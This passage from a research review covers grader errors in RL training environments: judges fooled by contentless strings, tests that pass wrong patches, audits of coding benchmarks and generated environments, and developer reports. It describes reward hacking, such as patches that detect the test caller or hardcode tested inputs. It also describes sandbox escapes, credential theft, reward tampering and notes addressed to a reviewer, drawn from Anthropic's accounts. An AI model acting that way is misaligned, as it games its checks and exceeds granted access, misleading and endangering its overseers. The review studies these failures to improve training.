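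A new search against two other models found 3,954 strings that the first search had missed. On 10.25% of questions, at least one of these strings still fooled the retrained judge, and the rate for three other retrained judges ranged from 8.75% to 31%. A typical string would work far less often, because a question counts toward these rates if any of the strings works on it. Li and colleagues did not train a policy to see whether it would find the new strings.

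Zhao and colleagues tried a version of the same idea that used fewer resources. They took 160,000 graded responses that another group had used to train a judge and added 20,000 examples, each a model's solution cut off after its first sentence and labelled as incorrect. The new 7-billion-parameter judge accepted their ten contentless responses 0.1% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the judge trained on the original data alone. Its accuracy on VerifyBench, a public benchmark of graded answers, was 94.45%, compared with 95.00% for the original judge. They did not repeat the failed training run with the new judge. When Li and colleagues tested the new judge with their own strings, it wrongly accepted at least one string on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset.

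### Why accuracy on fixed responses predicts so little

The 72-billion-parameter judge in Zhao's failed run scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, while a rule-based checker called math-verify scored 66.95%. Gupta and Joshi report that when the VerifyBench team trained policies against judges of different quality, judges with at least 92% accuracy improved the policy and those at or below 81% left it worse than before. Zhao's judge was accurate enough by that standard, but the run still failed.

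The arithmetic behind a fixed test explains the failure. Sort wrong responses into types, such as slips in calculation, misread questions and empty openers. If type k makes up a share q_k of the wrong responses and the grader passes it at a rate a_k, then

false-positive rate = Σ q_k · a_k

A fixed test set holds every q_k constant, usually at the values typical of an ordinary model's answers, but training raises q_k for the types with high a_k. Suppose a judge passes 1% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of empty openers, and one wrong response in 10,000 is an empty opener. The measured false-positive rate is 1.01%, compared with 1.00% without the flaw. A test set of 2,500 wrong responses has only a 22% chance of containing an opener. After a policy has converged on the opener, the false-positive rate is 90%.

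The obvious fix is to test the grader on responses designed to fool it, but such tests can overstate or understate how exploitable the grader is in training. Li and colleagues tested ten judges this way, then used three of them to train the 0.5-billion-parameter policy on MATH.

| Judge | MATH questions on which at least one attack string worked | Training with the small policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
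| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | No collapse |
| General-Verifier | 0.0% | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |

Omni-Judge was vulnerable to strings that imitate chat-format markers, but the small policy never wrote them, so the flaw had no effect on training. General-Verifier rejected all the strings but had a flaw that the search did not cover. When a response ended before giving an answer, the judge supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then approved it. About half of the 8,000 responses in each run were false positives. Static tests of this judge have also given conflicting results. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank response on 66.8% of MATH questions, while Li and colleagues tested the same set of ten contentless responses and recorded no successes on MATH. Differences in how the two groups prompted the judge or read its verdicts may explain the gap.

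An attack test measures how often the judge accepts an exploit, which is only one factor in the exposure that Lyu and colleagues calculated. A prediction also requires the share of the policy's own responses that contain the exploit, and that share changes during training.

A grader can also become less accurate as the policy improves, even when the policy isn't exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without access to reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing. They treat it as a hypothesis that judges with reference answers drift in the same way, because the evidence comes mainly from that one judge and was collected outside training. They also describe a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, that withstood attacks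 constructed from its own gradients but was still exploited once a policy trained against it.

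## What audits find in cheaply made environments

Auditors test a grader by giving it work whose correctness they know or can establish and counting the wrong verdicts, without training a policy on it. Whether a grader's errors are mainly wrong rejections or wrong acceptances depends mostly on its type. Rule-based answer checkers tend to reject correct answers, while test suites and model judges tend to accept wrong work. Tests written by a language model often reject correct work at first, but the filters developers then apply to their generated environments remove strict graders more readily than lenient ones.

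### Answer checkers reject and model judges accept

Xu and colleagues audited 226,000 rejected answers to 95,000 different mathematics problems and found that 38.5% of the rejections were mistaken. The checker had rejected at least one correct answer on 40,000 of the problems.

In their training runs, the checker's errors were concentrated on certain tasks rather than spread at random. About 20% of rollouts were false negatives, and the policy attempted each task eight times on each of 12 passes. If the errors had been random, a single pass would have produced at least one false negative on 83% of the tasks, since the chance of none in eight attempts is 0.8⁸, or 17%. After all 12 passes, only 46.7% of the tasks had produced a false negative for one model and 50.5% for the other. Tasks that the policy never solves cannot produce one, but early in training about 65% of groups already contained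 a correct response, so difficulty explains only part of the gap.

Gupta and Joshi collected grader error rates on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was 0.50. Rule-based checkers do much worse when answers are harder to put in a standard form. On general-science questions they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers, so a developer might well prefer a judge there despite its false positives.

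Not every model errs mainly by accepting wrong answers. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it compares and who built it than on its family.

### Test suites that pass wrong programs

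SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, a model writes a patch, or code change, that must pass the project's tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) searched 49 of these tasks for wrong patches that still pass. Rajan gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and asked for up to three patches that would pass without solving the issue. When a patch passed, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference patch on at least one input.

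Eleven of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. An earlier version of the audit counted 14, or about 28.5%, which is the figure Gupta and Joshi cite, but for three of those tasks the only patch that passed was a copy of the reference fix. One of the wrong patches behaved differently when it detected that a test function was calling it. Another set up encryption only for the exact file names in the test.

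The rate rose sharply with a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and fell again when Rajan hid the reference patch from it:

| Attacker | Tasks that pass a patch unlike the reference | Tasks where the difference shows on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

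A patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix, so the last column is the stricter measure. A policy in training does not see the reference solution, so the bottom row most closely matches its situation. All the tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

R2E-Gym, unlike the evaluation benchmark SWE-bench Verified, is a training collection built automatically from code changes. Sonnet 4 hacked between two and four of 16 R2E-Gym tasks. The count is a range because Rajan could not rerun the exploits for two of the tasks, and it replaces an earlier figure of at least 25%.

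These rates describe what a determined attacker can do. Rajan also studied ordinary agents by examining patches that were included in public training sets because they passed the tests. One set contains the attempts used to train a 32-billion-parameter agent on SWE-smith, a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working code. Of its 873 passing patches that were not identical to the reference, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from it on an input the issue describes. A model reviewed these 169 and judged 60, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. Most of the rest differed harmlessly, for instance in the order of results. The same procedure gave wrong-fix rates of 5.4% for R2E-Gym's attempts and 2.3% for Open-SWE-Traces, a set released by Nvidia. Models made all of these judgements, and no person checked them.

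A small share of the rewarded patches in these sets were wrong, but an attacker can get wrong patches past the tests on many more tasks. Neither number predicts what a policy would do after thousands of training updates against the same tests.

### Tests that refuse working fixes

OpenAI audited the same benchmark and found the opposite error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found material flaws in 59.4% of them:

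- **Tests that are too narrow (35.5%).** The tests demand a detail of implementation that the task does not mention. In one case they import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses any other name fails.
- **Tests that are too wide (18.8%).** The tests check extra functionality. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

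OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, so it was bound to find mostly tests that reject correct work. It found 82 flawed tasks, which means at least 16% of the full benchmark is flawed even if the other 362 tasks have no faults. The benchmark was not cheap to make, because three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to select the 500.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built from similar sources, but withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. Agents supervised by a researcher then confirmed 200 as broken, and a panel of engineers confirmed 249. Besides overly strict tests, the auditors found instructions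 that omit something the tests require, instructions that mislead, and tests with too little coverage. The agents found low coverage in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, while the engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4%.

Scale AI released a successor, SWE-bench Pro V2, after engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks. Rajan used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 tasks in the repaired version and still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of them. Studying failures uncovers tests that are too strict, while trying to cheat uncovers tests that are too weak, so neither audit shows how common one kind of error is relative to the other.

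Both benchmarks measure finished models, and AI developers do not normally train on them. But training collections that take their tasks and tests from the history of software projects have the same weakness, because the projects' programmers wrote those tests to confirm one particular change, not to recognise every correct solution.

In training, an overly narrow test would leave most groups of attempts without a single pass, so the policy would learn nothing unless it remembered the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the auditors had thought almost impossible. On one, its reasoning drew on the project's release notes to name a parameter that the task did not mention. Rewarding such recall on many tasks would strengthen a single habit that has little to do with solving the problem, even though the patches are correct.

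### Tests that a language model writes

Cheap environments often use tests written by a model. Rajan asked Sonnet 4 to write tests that would block the exploits already found, then ran each test on the reference patch, which any sound test must accept. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the patch. Their bugs included a wrong import path and an assertion that contradicted the function's documented behaviour. In a study Rajan cites, only 9.21% of complete model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

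The model's job was to write a test that fails on a particular wrong patch, but a broken test also fails on it. A developer who checks only that tests fail on wrong patches will keep broken tests.

A second model judged whether each test blocked the exploit it targeted, and its verdicts were also poor. Of 61 favourable verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code, 30 were wrong. In one configuration, the judge reported seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired when only one was. Models from the same family wrote the tests and judged them, but the tests tended towards rejection and the judge towards acceptance.

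### What generated environments have to pass

Many developers now generate whole environments with language models. They discard a large share of the candidates, but mostly because they are impossible to solve or don't run.

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) generated command-line tasks for agents. A model wrote each task, the files and software it needs, and its tests. The researchers checked that the tests failed before any work was done, then had OpenAI's o3 try each task 16 times and kept the tasks it solved at least once. This step removed about half of the candidates and left 3,255.

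Other pipelines apply weaker checks. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) generated machine learning research tasks and required only that each task run from start to finish and return a finite score. *SCALECUA* (2026) generated desktop software tasks, each graded by its own small program, and measured how many of these programs execute. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside audit of TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 generated terminal environments. The audit checked for eight kinds of flaw, including weak tests and tests that don't match the task.

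| Environments | Requirement | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, terminal tasks | o3 solves the task at least once in 16 attempts | about half |
| *ML-AutoResearch*, research tasks | the task runs and returns a finite score | 60.7% (555 of 914) |
| *SCALECUA*, desktop tasks | the generated judge program executes | 94.5% |
| TMax, audited by Yao and colleagues | none of the eight kinds of flaw | under 40% |

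A judge program that runs may still give wrong verdicts, so the 94.5% figure does not measure accuracy. A task that runs may also be unsolvable. On 72 of the 555 tasks in *ML-AutoResearch*, GPT-5 never produced a valid solution in up to 256 attempts, which could mean that the tasks are hard or that their evaluators are broken.

The audit of TMax comes closest to showing that generating models write superficial checks, since weak tests are among the flaws it found. But its auditors had the environments assessed against written criteria rather than running them, and they warn that this method both flags sound environments and misses flawed ones. Given how often the judge in Rajan's study was wrong, the audit's figure of over 60% flawed environments is uncertain. Yao and colleagues then removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500. Training on these gave larger gains than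 training on the full collection, but the researchers also added a penalty for repetitive behaviour, so the filter may explain only part of the difference.

A solvability filter removes only graders that reject everything. A grader that rejects most correct work usually passes the filter. If o3 solves a task 80% of the time, but the tests accept only one correct solution in five because they demand a particular file name, each attempt has a 16% chance of passing. The chance of at least one pass in 16 attempts is 94%, so the task will probably stay in the collection, with a J of 0.2 or less.

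Lenient graders pass the filter more often than sound ones, so their share grows. In an invented example, 40% of candidates have sound graders, 40% have graders that reject everything and 20% have graders that accept some wrong work. If the filter keeps 90% of the sound graders and all of the lenient ones, the lenient share rises from 20% to 36%. This suggests how model-written tests can mostly reject correct work when first written, while the finished collection still contains many weak ones.

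The overview *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* lists four common filters. Developers keep tasks that a strong model can solve, that not every model solves immediately, that don't duplicate a benchmark, and that give the current policy something to learn. The second filter would catch a grader that accepts anything, but none of them tests whether a plausible wrong answer passes. Gandhi and colleagues kept tasks that o3 solved on all 16 attempts, and these make up about half of their collection. Some of these tasks may be easy and others may have weak tests, but the pass rate does not distinguish them.

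Some developers do look for weak graders. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers had an agent try to cheat on generated terminal tasks, then removed every task it hacked. They also required the grader to test each requirement in the task. The number of tasks this kind of filter removes depends on which model attacks them, as the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5 shows. In another audit that Rajan cites, automated attackers hacked 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks, or 16%.

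*Terminal-Universe* (2026) tested whether the verdicts of generated graders are useful by training a model to imitate a stronger model's attempts, once on all of them and once on only those that passed. On the simpler tasks, the graders rejected 28% of attempts, and leaving these out made almost no difference to the score (56.4 against 56.0). On the harder tasks, they rejected about half, and the model trained on only the passing attempts scored 55.4, against 53.2 for the model trained on all of them. The verdicts seem somewhat informative on hard tasks, but the gain is no larger than the reported uncertainty in the scores.

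### Errors within one group of rollouts

If a grader's errors recur on a task, they should also occur together among that task's rollouts. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, September 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 (interval 0.50 to 0.56) between such errors when Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 24,998 mathematics problems eight times each. At that correlation, the formula for effective sample size implies that eight rollouts carry as much information about grader error as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones.

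Xin acknowledges that differences in difficulty can produce such a correlation, because the calculation pools problems with different error rates. If the error rate were 5% on half of the problems and 75% on the other half, and errors were independent across rollouts of the same problem, the pooled correlation would be 0.51.

A further weakness is that Xin computed the correlation from the checkers' verdicts and the answer keys, without the human judgements of correctness that the study collected for another purpose. This calculation probably cannot fully separate a checker's mistakes from the policy's wrong answers, which naturally cluster on hard problems. The 0.53 figure is therefore weak evidence about graders.

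The within-group correlation of checker errors varied by type of answer. It was 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots, but 0.09 for answers with stray whitespace and practically zero for answers with a unit. Errors with a low correlation can still be systematic. Some rollouts of a problem may end the answer in a stray space while others don't, so the checker rejects only part of the group, but it has this same flaw on every problem. Within-group correlation therefore detects errors tied to the task but can miss errors tied to a habit of the policy.

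### Fixed, shared or redrawn

The table sorts the flaws by how they recur and by whether one habit can affect many tasks.

| Flaw | Direction | How it recurs | Can one habit affect many tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker refuses a format | rejects | shared | yes, by avoiding the format |
| Answer key has unusual wording or omits a valid answer | rejects | single-task | no |
| Test demands a name the task does not mention | rejects | single-task | only by recalling original fixes |
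| Model-written test contains a bug | mostly rejects | single-task, unless the model repeats the bug | rarely |
| Test suite misses a particular bug | accepts | single-task | only by writing for the tested inputs |
| Judge approves a stock phrase | accepts | shared | yes |
| Judge's verdict varies between runs | both | redrawn | no |

This list supports the claim that most flaws in cheaply made environments stay the same each time an answer is graded. Tests and rule-based checkers are mostly deterministic. The only errors here that clearly change from one grading to the next come from judges whose output varies, as Ayyagari measured. Tests that depend on timing or machine load would add others.

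The evidence is somewhat one-sided because auditors set out to find repeatable errors, not random ones. Rajan ran each script twice on the reference patch and dropped every input whose result changed, which excluded that unstable behaviour from the count. Measuring how often tests fail at random would require running the same solution many times.

"Noise" is a misleading name for the flaws in the shared rows, but it fits those in the single-task rows if they have little in common, as with the MBPP test gaps that did little harm in training.

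Gaps in test suites are hard to classify as random errors or exploitable flaws, because each gap lets a different wrong program through but one strategy can exploit many of them. Rajan found wrong fixes in SWE-smith's training data, including a patch that makes an exception for the exact path the test checks and another that recognises the test's random seeds and returns stored answers. On SWE-bench Pro V2, one exploit was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. These programs share no code, but all were written for the tested inputs, and a policy rewarded for doing this on one task could do it on the next.

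This habit earns reward only if the policy can read or guess the tests. With Sonnet 5.5 as attacker, only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line work, were hackable, and only when the attacker had read the grader. Where the agent can access an environment's tests, the same behaviour may exploit flaws that look unrelated. The audits count the tasks that have a flaw but do not measure how many tasks the same behaviour would exploit, which is the number that matters for training.

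### Cost and the kind of error

None of these audits relates the cost of building an environment to the kind of error its grader makes, and Gupta and Joshi report no such study among the 58 they review. The nearest comparison used Sonnet 4 to attack tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which experts had screened, and from R2E-Gym, which was built automatically. The model hacked 22.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and between 12.5% and 25% of the R2E-Gym tasks. The R2E-Gym sample had only 16 tasks, so the comparison could miss even a large difference.

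Sonnet 5.5 hacked 23% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 8% in DeepSWE (another coding benchmark), and 3% in Terminal-Bench 4.1. The builders' effort may explain some of the gap between these rates, but the benchmarks also differ in the kind of work they contain and how much of it a test can check. A proper comparison would require building the same tasks on several budgets and auditing them all with the same attacker and the same set of known correct solutions.

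## What laboratories and environment builders report

People who buy, build or train on environments professionally have seen far more graders than any auditor, but they seldom publish figures. Their accounts may also be biased, because sellers gain when buyers worry about quality and developers choose which of their failures to disclose.

### What buyers ask for

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in early 2026, nine in calls and nine in writing, for a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The interviewees worked at startups that sell environments, at the largest AI developers, and at newer companies that train models. They consistently named robustness against reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, as the most important mark of quality. One researcher said a model might search for a solution, or find it in a later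 version of the code it was supposed to fix. A founder said securing a grader against such tricks takes many rounds.

Barber and Denain do not say how many of the 18 people raised each point, and most of their quotations come from startup founders and researchers at the newer companies. Founders have a commercial reason to say that quality is hard to achieve, but researchers who use the environments said the same, which makes the claim more credible. Nobody gave an error rate.

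Interviewees also wanted tasks that the model sometimes solves. Several set a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. An impossible task can meet these minimums just as a hard one can if its grader occasionally passes wrong responses. If the grader passes 1% of them, an impossible task has a 47% chance of at least one pass in 64 attempts and a 72% chance in 128. One founder would accept a task with no passes only if a person had solved it without seeing the answer, but a single false pass would make that check seem unnecessary.

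One person suggested retiring tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70%. A task that the policy has learned to exploit would also reach that rate, and this rule would remove it only after the policy had practised the exploit. Another researcher wanted tasks that draw on shared skills. Shared skills let learning in one environment help with the next, but they also mean an exploit can work in more environments.

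One founder called maintaining quality while scaling the number one bottleneck. The difficulty was in managing experts and checking their work, not in finding them. A researcher worried that contractors were handing the work to language models, in which case tests written by different people could contain the same model's mistakes. Another researcher complained that buggy copies of websites, hastily written with AI, had left many useless environments in circulation.

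### What a cheap task costs

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a developer who saves money on tasks loses more on training. They say that buying more tasks on a fixed budget means less work goes into each, which weakens the reward signal and narrows the range of problems. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments, so it profits if buyers agree.

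They price compute at what xAI charged for output from its model Grok 4, $15 per million tokens, because a developer could sell the same compute at that price. They expected the average attempt to grow from about 100,000 tokens to 500,000 within a year, and assumed 64 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1:

500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480 per task per run

Developers reuse tasks in several research and production runs. Five uses of a task bring its compute cost to $2,400, and a developer who spent only $100 on the task would waste much of that. With the 100,000-token attempts of August 2025, five uses cost $480, which matches the essay's advice at the time not to spend much less than $500 per task.

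Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gave a lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). It guessed that a hard software task takes 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total.

Because the signal-to-noise ratio grows with J√N, much depends on these estimates. Suppose a developer has $1 million for tasks and compute together, and can buy tasks at $200 or $2,000, the ends of the usual price range that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave. Suppose also that both kinds of task teach equally well, that the expensive tasks have perfect graders, and that the cheap tasks' graders make only random errors.

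| Compute per task | Tasks at $200 each | Tasks at $2,000 each | J at which the cheap tasks break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 4,762 | 498 | 0.32 |
| $1,000 | 833 | 333 | 0.63 |
| $2,400 | 385 | 227 | 0.77 |

When each task uses more compute, a cheaper grader frees up money for fewer extra tasks, so it must be more accurate to be worth using. A judge with J = 0.50, like the one Gupta and Joshi report for MATH-500, would be worth using only if compute cost less than $400 per task.

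Erdil and colleagues base their argument only on the weak signal from bad tasks, so in their account a bad task wastes at most its own price and compute. An exploitable flaw can do much more damage, because the policy may use the exploit on other tasks and the developer may have to repeat training that also included sound environments.

The essay predicted that within about a year, AI developers would favour quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. In early 2026, tasks still usually cost $200 to $2,000, and $20,000 tasks were rare. That was only about halfway through the forecast year, so these prices are evidence against the prediction but not conclusive.

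Evidence on the shift to quality is mixed. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the data supplier Mercor describes a move from low-skilled crowdsourcing to teams of experts. But Mercor sells expert work, and it dates the change to around 2024, before the prediction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than ever and faster than it could vet them. It then stopped to repair them, so in this case attention to quality came after a push for quantity.

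Complaints about poor environments have also led some people to expect a sudden jump in AI progress once developers get good ones. Redwood Research replies that improvements in environments are already part of the trend, that they probably drove much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and that progress would slow without more of them. It also estimates that a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress. Random errors at J = 0.5 raise the number of rollouts needed fourfold, so by this rough conversion, replacing every such grader with a perfect one would gain at most half a year, and only once. Redwood Research's reply rests on judgement about trends and includes no measurements of environments. The conversion also fits errors that waste compute better than flaws that teach the wrong behaviour.

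### Defects outside the grader

The reward also depends on the harness, the software around the grader. For an agent, this may be a simulated shop, code editor or customer database. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, a post by Auriel W for the newsletter Latent Space, lists the harness defects that Auriel W has repeatedly found over years of reading agents' transcripts. Auriel W, who worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, says that broken environments do worse than "add some noise", because the model learns the wrong things. Sorting the defects by type of error partly supports this claim.

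| Defect | What happens in training | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| A busy customer database returns old records | Sensible actions lose reward, so the agent learns to avoid the correct procedure | shared false negative |
| Tests accept code with the expected outputs written into it | The agent copies the outputs and leaves the bug | shared exploitable flaw |
| The grader looks only at whether a support ticket is marked "resolved" | The agent closes tickets without helping the customer | shared exploitable flaw |
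| Leftovers from one attempt affect the next | The agent gains or loses reward for things it did not do | close to random |
| Rounding gives excellent and mediocre work the same reward | The responses in a group tie, so the step changes nothing | lost signal |
| A slow request returns a default value in place of an error | The agent never learns to retry | unrealistic setting |
| The data are too clean, or the software has buttons that the real product lacks | The agent learns habits that fail in real use | unrealistic setting |

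A perfect grader would not fix the defects in the last two rows, since it would correctly score work done in the wrong setting. Only the leftovers resemble random error, and only if they are unrelated to the new attempt. The list comes from one practitioner's experience, with invented examples and no counts, so it doesn't show which defects are common.

Auriel W also complains of harnesses that crash at random. These crashes can still cause a systematic error, because longer attempts have more chances to crash. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of crashing the environment, and the grader counts a crash as a failure. A careful method that takes 100 actions and would otherwise succeed 90% of the time then scores 0.33 on average. A hasty method that takes 10 actions and would otherwise succeed half the time scores 0.45, so training favours the hasty method. Auriel W's advice to exclude crashed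 episodes would remove this bias, because crashes would no longer count as failures. Auriel W also advises fixing the harness before blaming the model if more than 5% of episodes fail because of the environment.

### Flaws that surfaced in Anthropic's training runs

Anthropic's account is the most detailed from a developer of frontier models. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that did not. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic reverted to a version from before these behaviors appeared and changed the environments.

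The notes to the reviewer are direct evidence on whether a habit learned in some environments carries over to others, which the growth equation does not settle. A flaw may therefore affect a policy's behaviour in many more environments than those that reward the habit. Anthropic does not say how often the notes appeared, but it is unlikely to have discarded three days of training over a trivial effect.

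Anthropic's system card for the same model, a report published with it in April 2026, does give rates. Researchers sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of training and had Claude Opus 4.6 summarise them and flag surprising behaviour. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it skip the work. It succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2%, the model gained more access to its computer than the task allowed, for instance by recovering information that had been deliberately hidden from it.

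These rates are low, but a run of ten million episodes would include about a thousand successful downloads, and training would reinforce every one that the grader rewarded. The rates are also averages over training, so they don't show whether the behaviour was becoming more common. The weakness was in the sandbox, the isolated computer in which the model works. Tasks that use the same kind of sandbox share its flaws, even when each has its own carefully written grader.

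By spring, Anthropic's automated review was flagging environments faster than people could decide what to do about them. The company also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic avoids this because it may teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company traced the accident to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its environments, another case of shared infrastructure spreading a mistake across tasks.

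In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It fixed the flagged environments before using them again. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and that it had missed other flawed environments.

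Anthropic's experience suggests that the share of graders with a flaw, c, can rise as the collection grows, although the decomposition over environments treats it as constant. For example, suppose 10% of new environments are flawed, and reviewers can check 1,000 a month and catch 80% of the flawed ones. If a company builds 1,000 a month and discards the ones they catch, about 2% of the environments it uses are flawed. If it builds 3,000 and also uses the unchecked ones, about 7.5% are flawed.

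Anthropic's 10% figure combines exploitable flaws with tasks that don't work, in unstated proportions, so it doesn't estimate how often graders err. It also counts environments rather than tasks, and Barber and Denain note that a single computer-use environment may support hundreds of tasks. This kind of review would also miss some errors. A monitor that looks for surprising behaviour will catch a model downloading the answers, but a correct answer that a checker wrongly rejects looks like any other failed attempt. Random errors only slow learning, so they give nobody a reason to investigate a particular environment. Developers' reports therefore show that models find exploitable flaws in large training runs, but they can't show how common those flaws are among all grading errors.

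### Many flaws and one habit

Audits don't show whether flaws with nothing obvious in common can reward the same general behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that Anthropic knew were hackable. Monitors had caught a model exploiting some of them in real training runs, and reviewers had found flaws in others.

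The model learned to exploit them. It then behaved much worse in cybersecurity exercises where another language model simulated the results of its actions. In these exercises, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials, attacked outside companies' systems to steal an answer key, and tampered with its own reward. When a scenario had no clear grader, or no reward for misbehaving, the model appeared well behaved. The starting model never carried out unauthorised attacks in the same simulations, and none of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree.

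The result suggests that training on 80 environments that reward different tricks can strengthen a shared tendency to do whatever satisfies the grader. In the decomposition, such flaws belong partly to the shared push c·f, not only to the single-task terms that cancel. The main evidence against this comes from the MBPP runs with weak tests, where false positives did not spread, but those models were small and the exercises short.

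Qi and colleagues chose environments they knew to be hackable, so the experiment does not show what share of the environments in a normal collection would have the same effect. It also doesn't test whether adding sound environments would dilute the effect.

Tasks that reject all honest work may contribute to the same habit. Anthropic reports that environments where cheating is possible or necessary contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. When no honest attempt can pass, only cheating can score above the group's average, so a broken test wastes compute and can also reinforce an exploit as soon as the policy finds one.

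Anthropic's experiment followed several incidents in which AI agents attacked real computer systems during safety tests. Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic says cheating in training was not the only cause. In a later assessment of its own incidents, it investigated why the agents also tended to explain away evidence that a supposed simulation was real. Training transcripts contained examples of this behaviour, but it did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its environments don't directly reward the behaviour.

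Developers disagree about whether reward hacking becomes easier or harder to prevent as models improve. Barber and Denain write that models got better at avoiding reward hacking over the year before their interviews, and Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos Preview cheated less than all its predecessors on a set of impossible coding tasks. Qi and colleagues, however, expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter. Both can be true, because a newer model may be less inclined to cheat when given the same opportunity, yet able to exploit flaws that its predecessors could not. For example, a more skilled model may get around sandbox network restrictions that stopped an earlier one.

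## Telling the two kinds apart, and remedies for each

How to fix grader errors depends on whether they vary randomly from one grading to the next or repeat, so a developer can't choose a remedy from the error rate alone. If a method restores learning under one kind of error and does nothing under the other, that is evidence that the two kinds differ in practice, not only by definition.

### What to measure

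The easiest check is to grade the same responses twice. If a judge passes a wrong response with probability p on each run, two runs give different grades with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% for p = 0.05. A deterministic checker gives the same grade every time, even when its answer key is wrong.

Finding fixed flaws in a grader takes a second, trusted grader, such as a longer test suite, an exact calculation or a careful person. The developer has to apply it repeatedly to the policy's own outputs, because these change during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend that every training study report error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, along with both the oracle reward and the training reward. But almost all the error rates they collected were measured on fixed sets of responses.

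The two rewards are linked by a simple identity. With a for the false-positive rate and b for the false-negative rate,

training reward − oracle reward = a × (share of wrong responses) − b × (share of correct responses)

Suppose two graders each pass 5% of wrong responses at the start and never reject a correct one. The coin grader passes any wrong response with a 5% chance, drawn independently each time it grades. The phrase grader passes every response containing a stock phrase, which 5% of wrong responses contain at first. The policy starts with 10% correct responses, and the growth equation used earlier for exploits gives the policy's behaviour at training time t.

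| Measurement | Coin grader | Phrase grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses that pass, out of 1,000 at the start | 45 | 45 |
| Of those 45, how many pass a second grading | about 2 | 45 |
| False-positive rate at t = 0, 3 and 6 | 5%, 5%, 5% | 5%, 51%, 96% |
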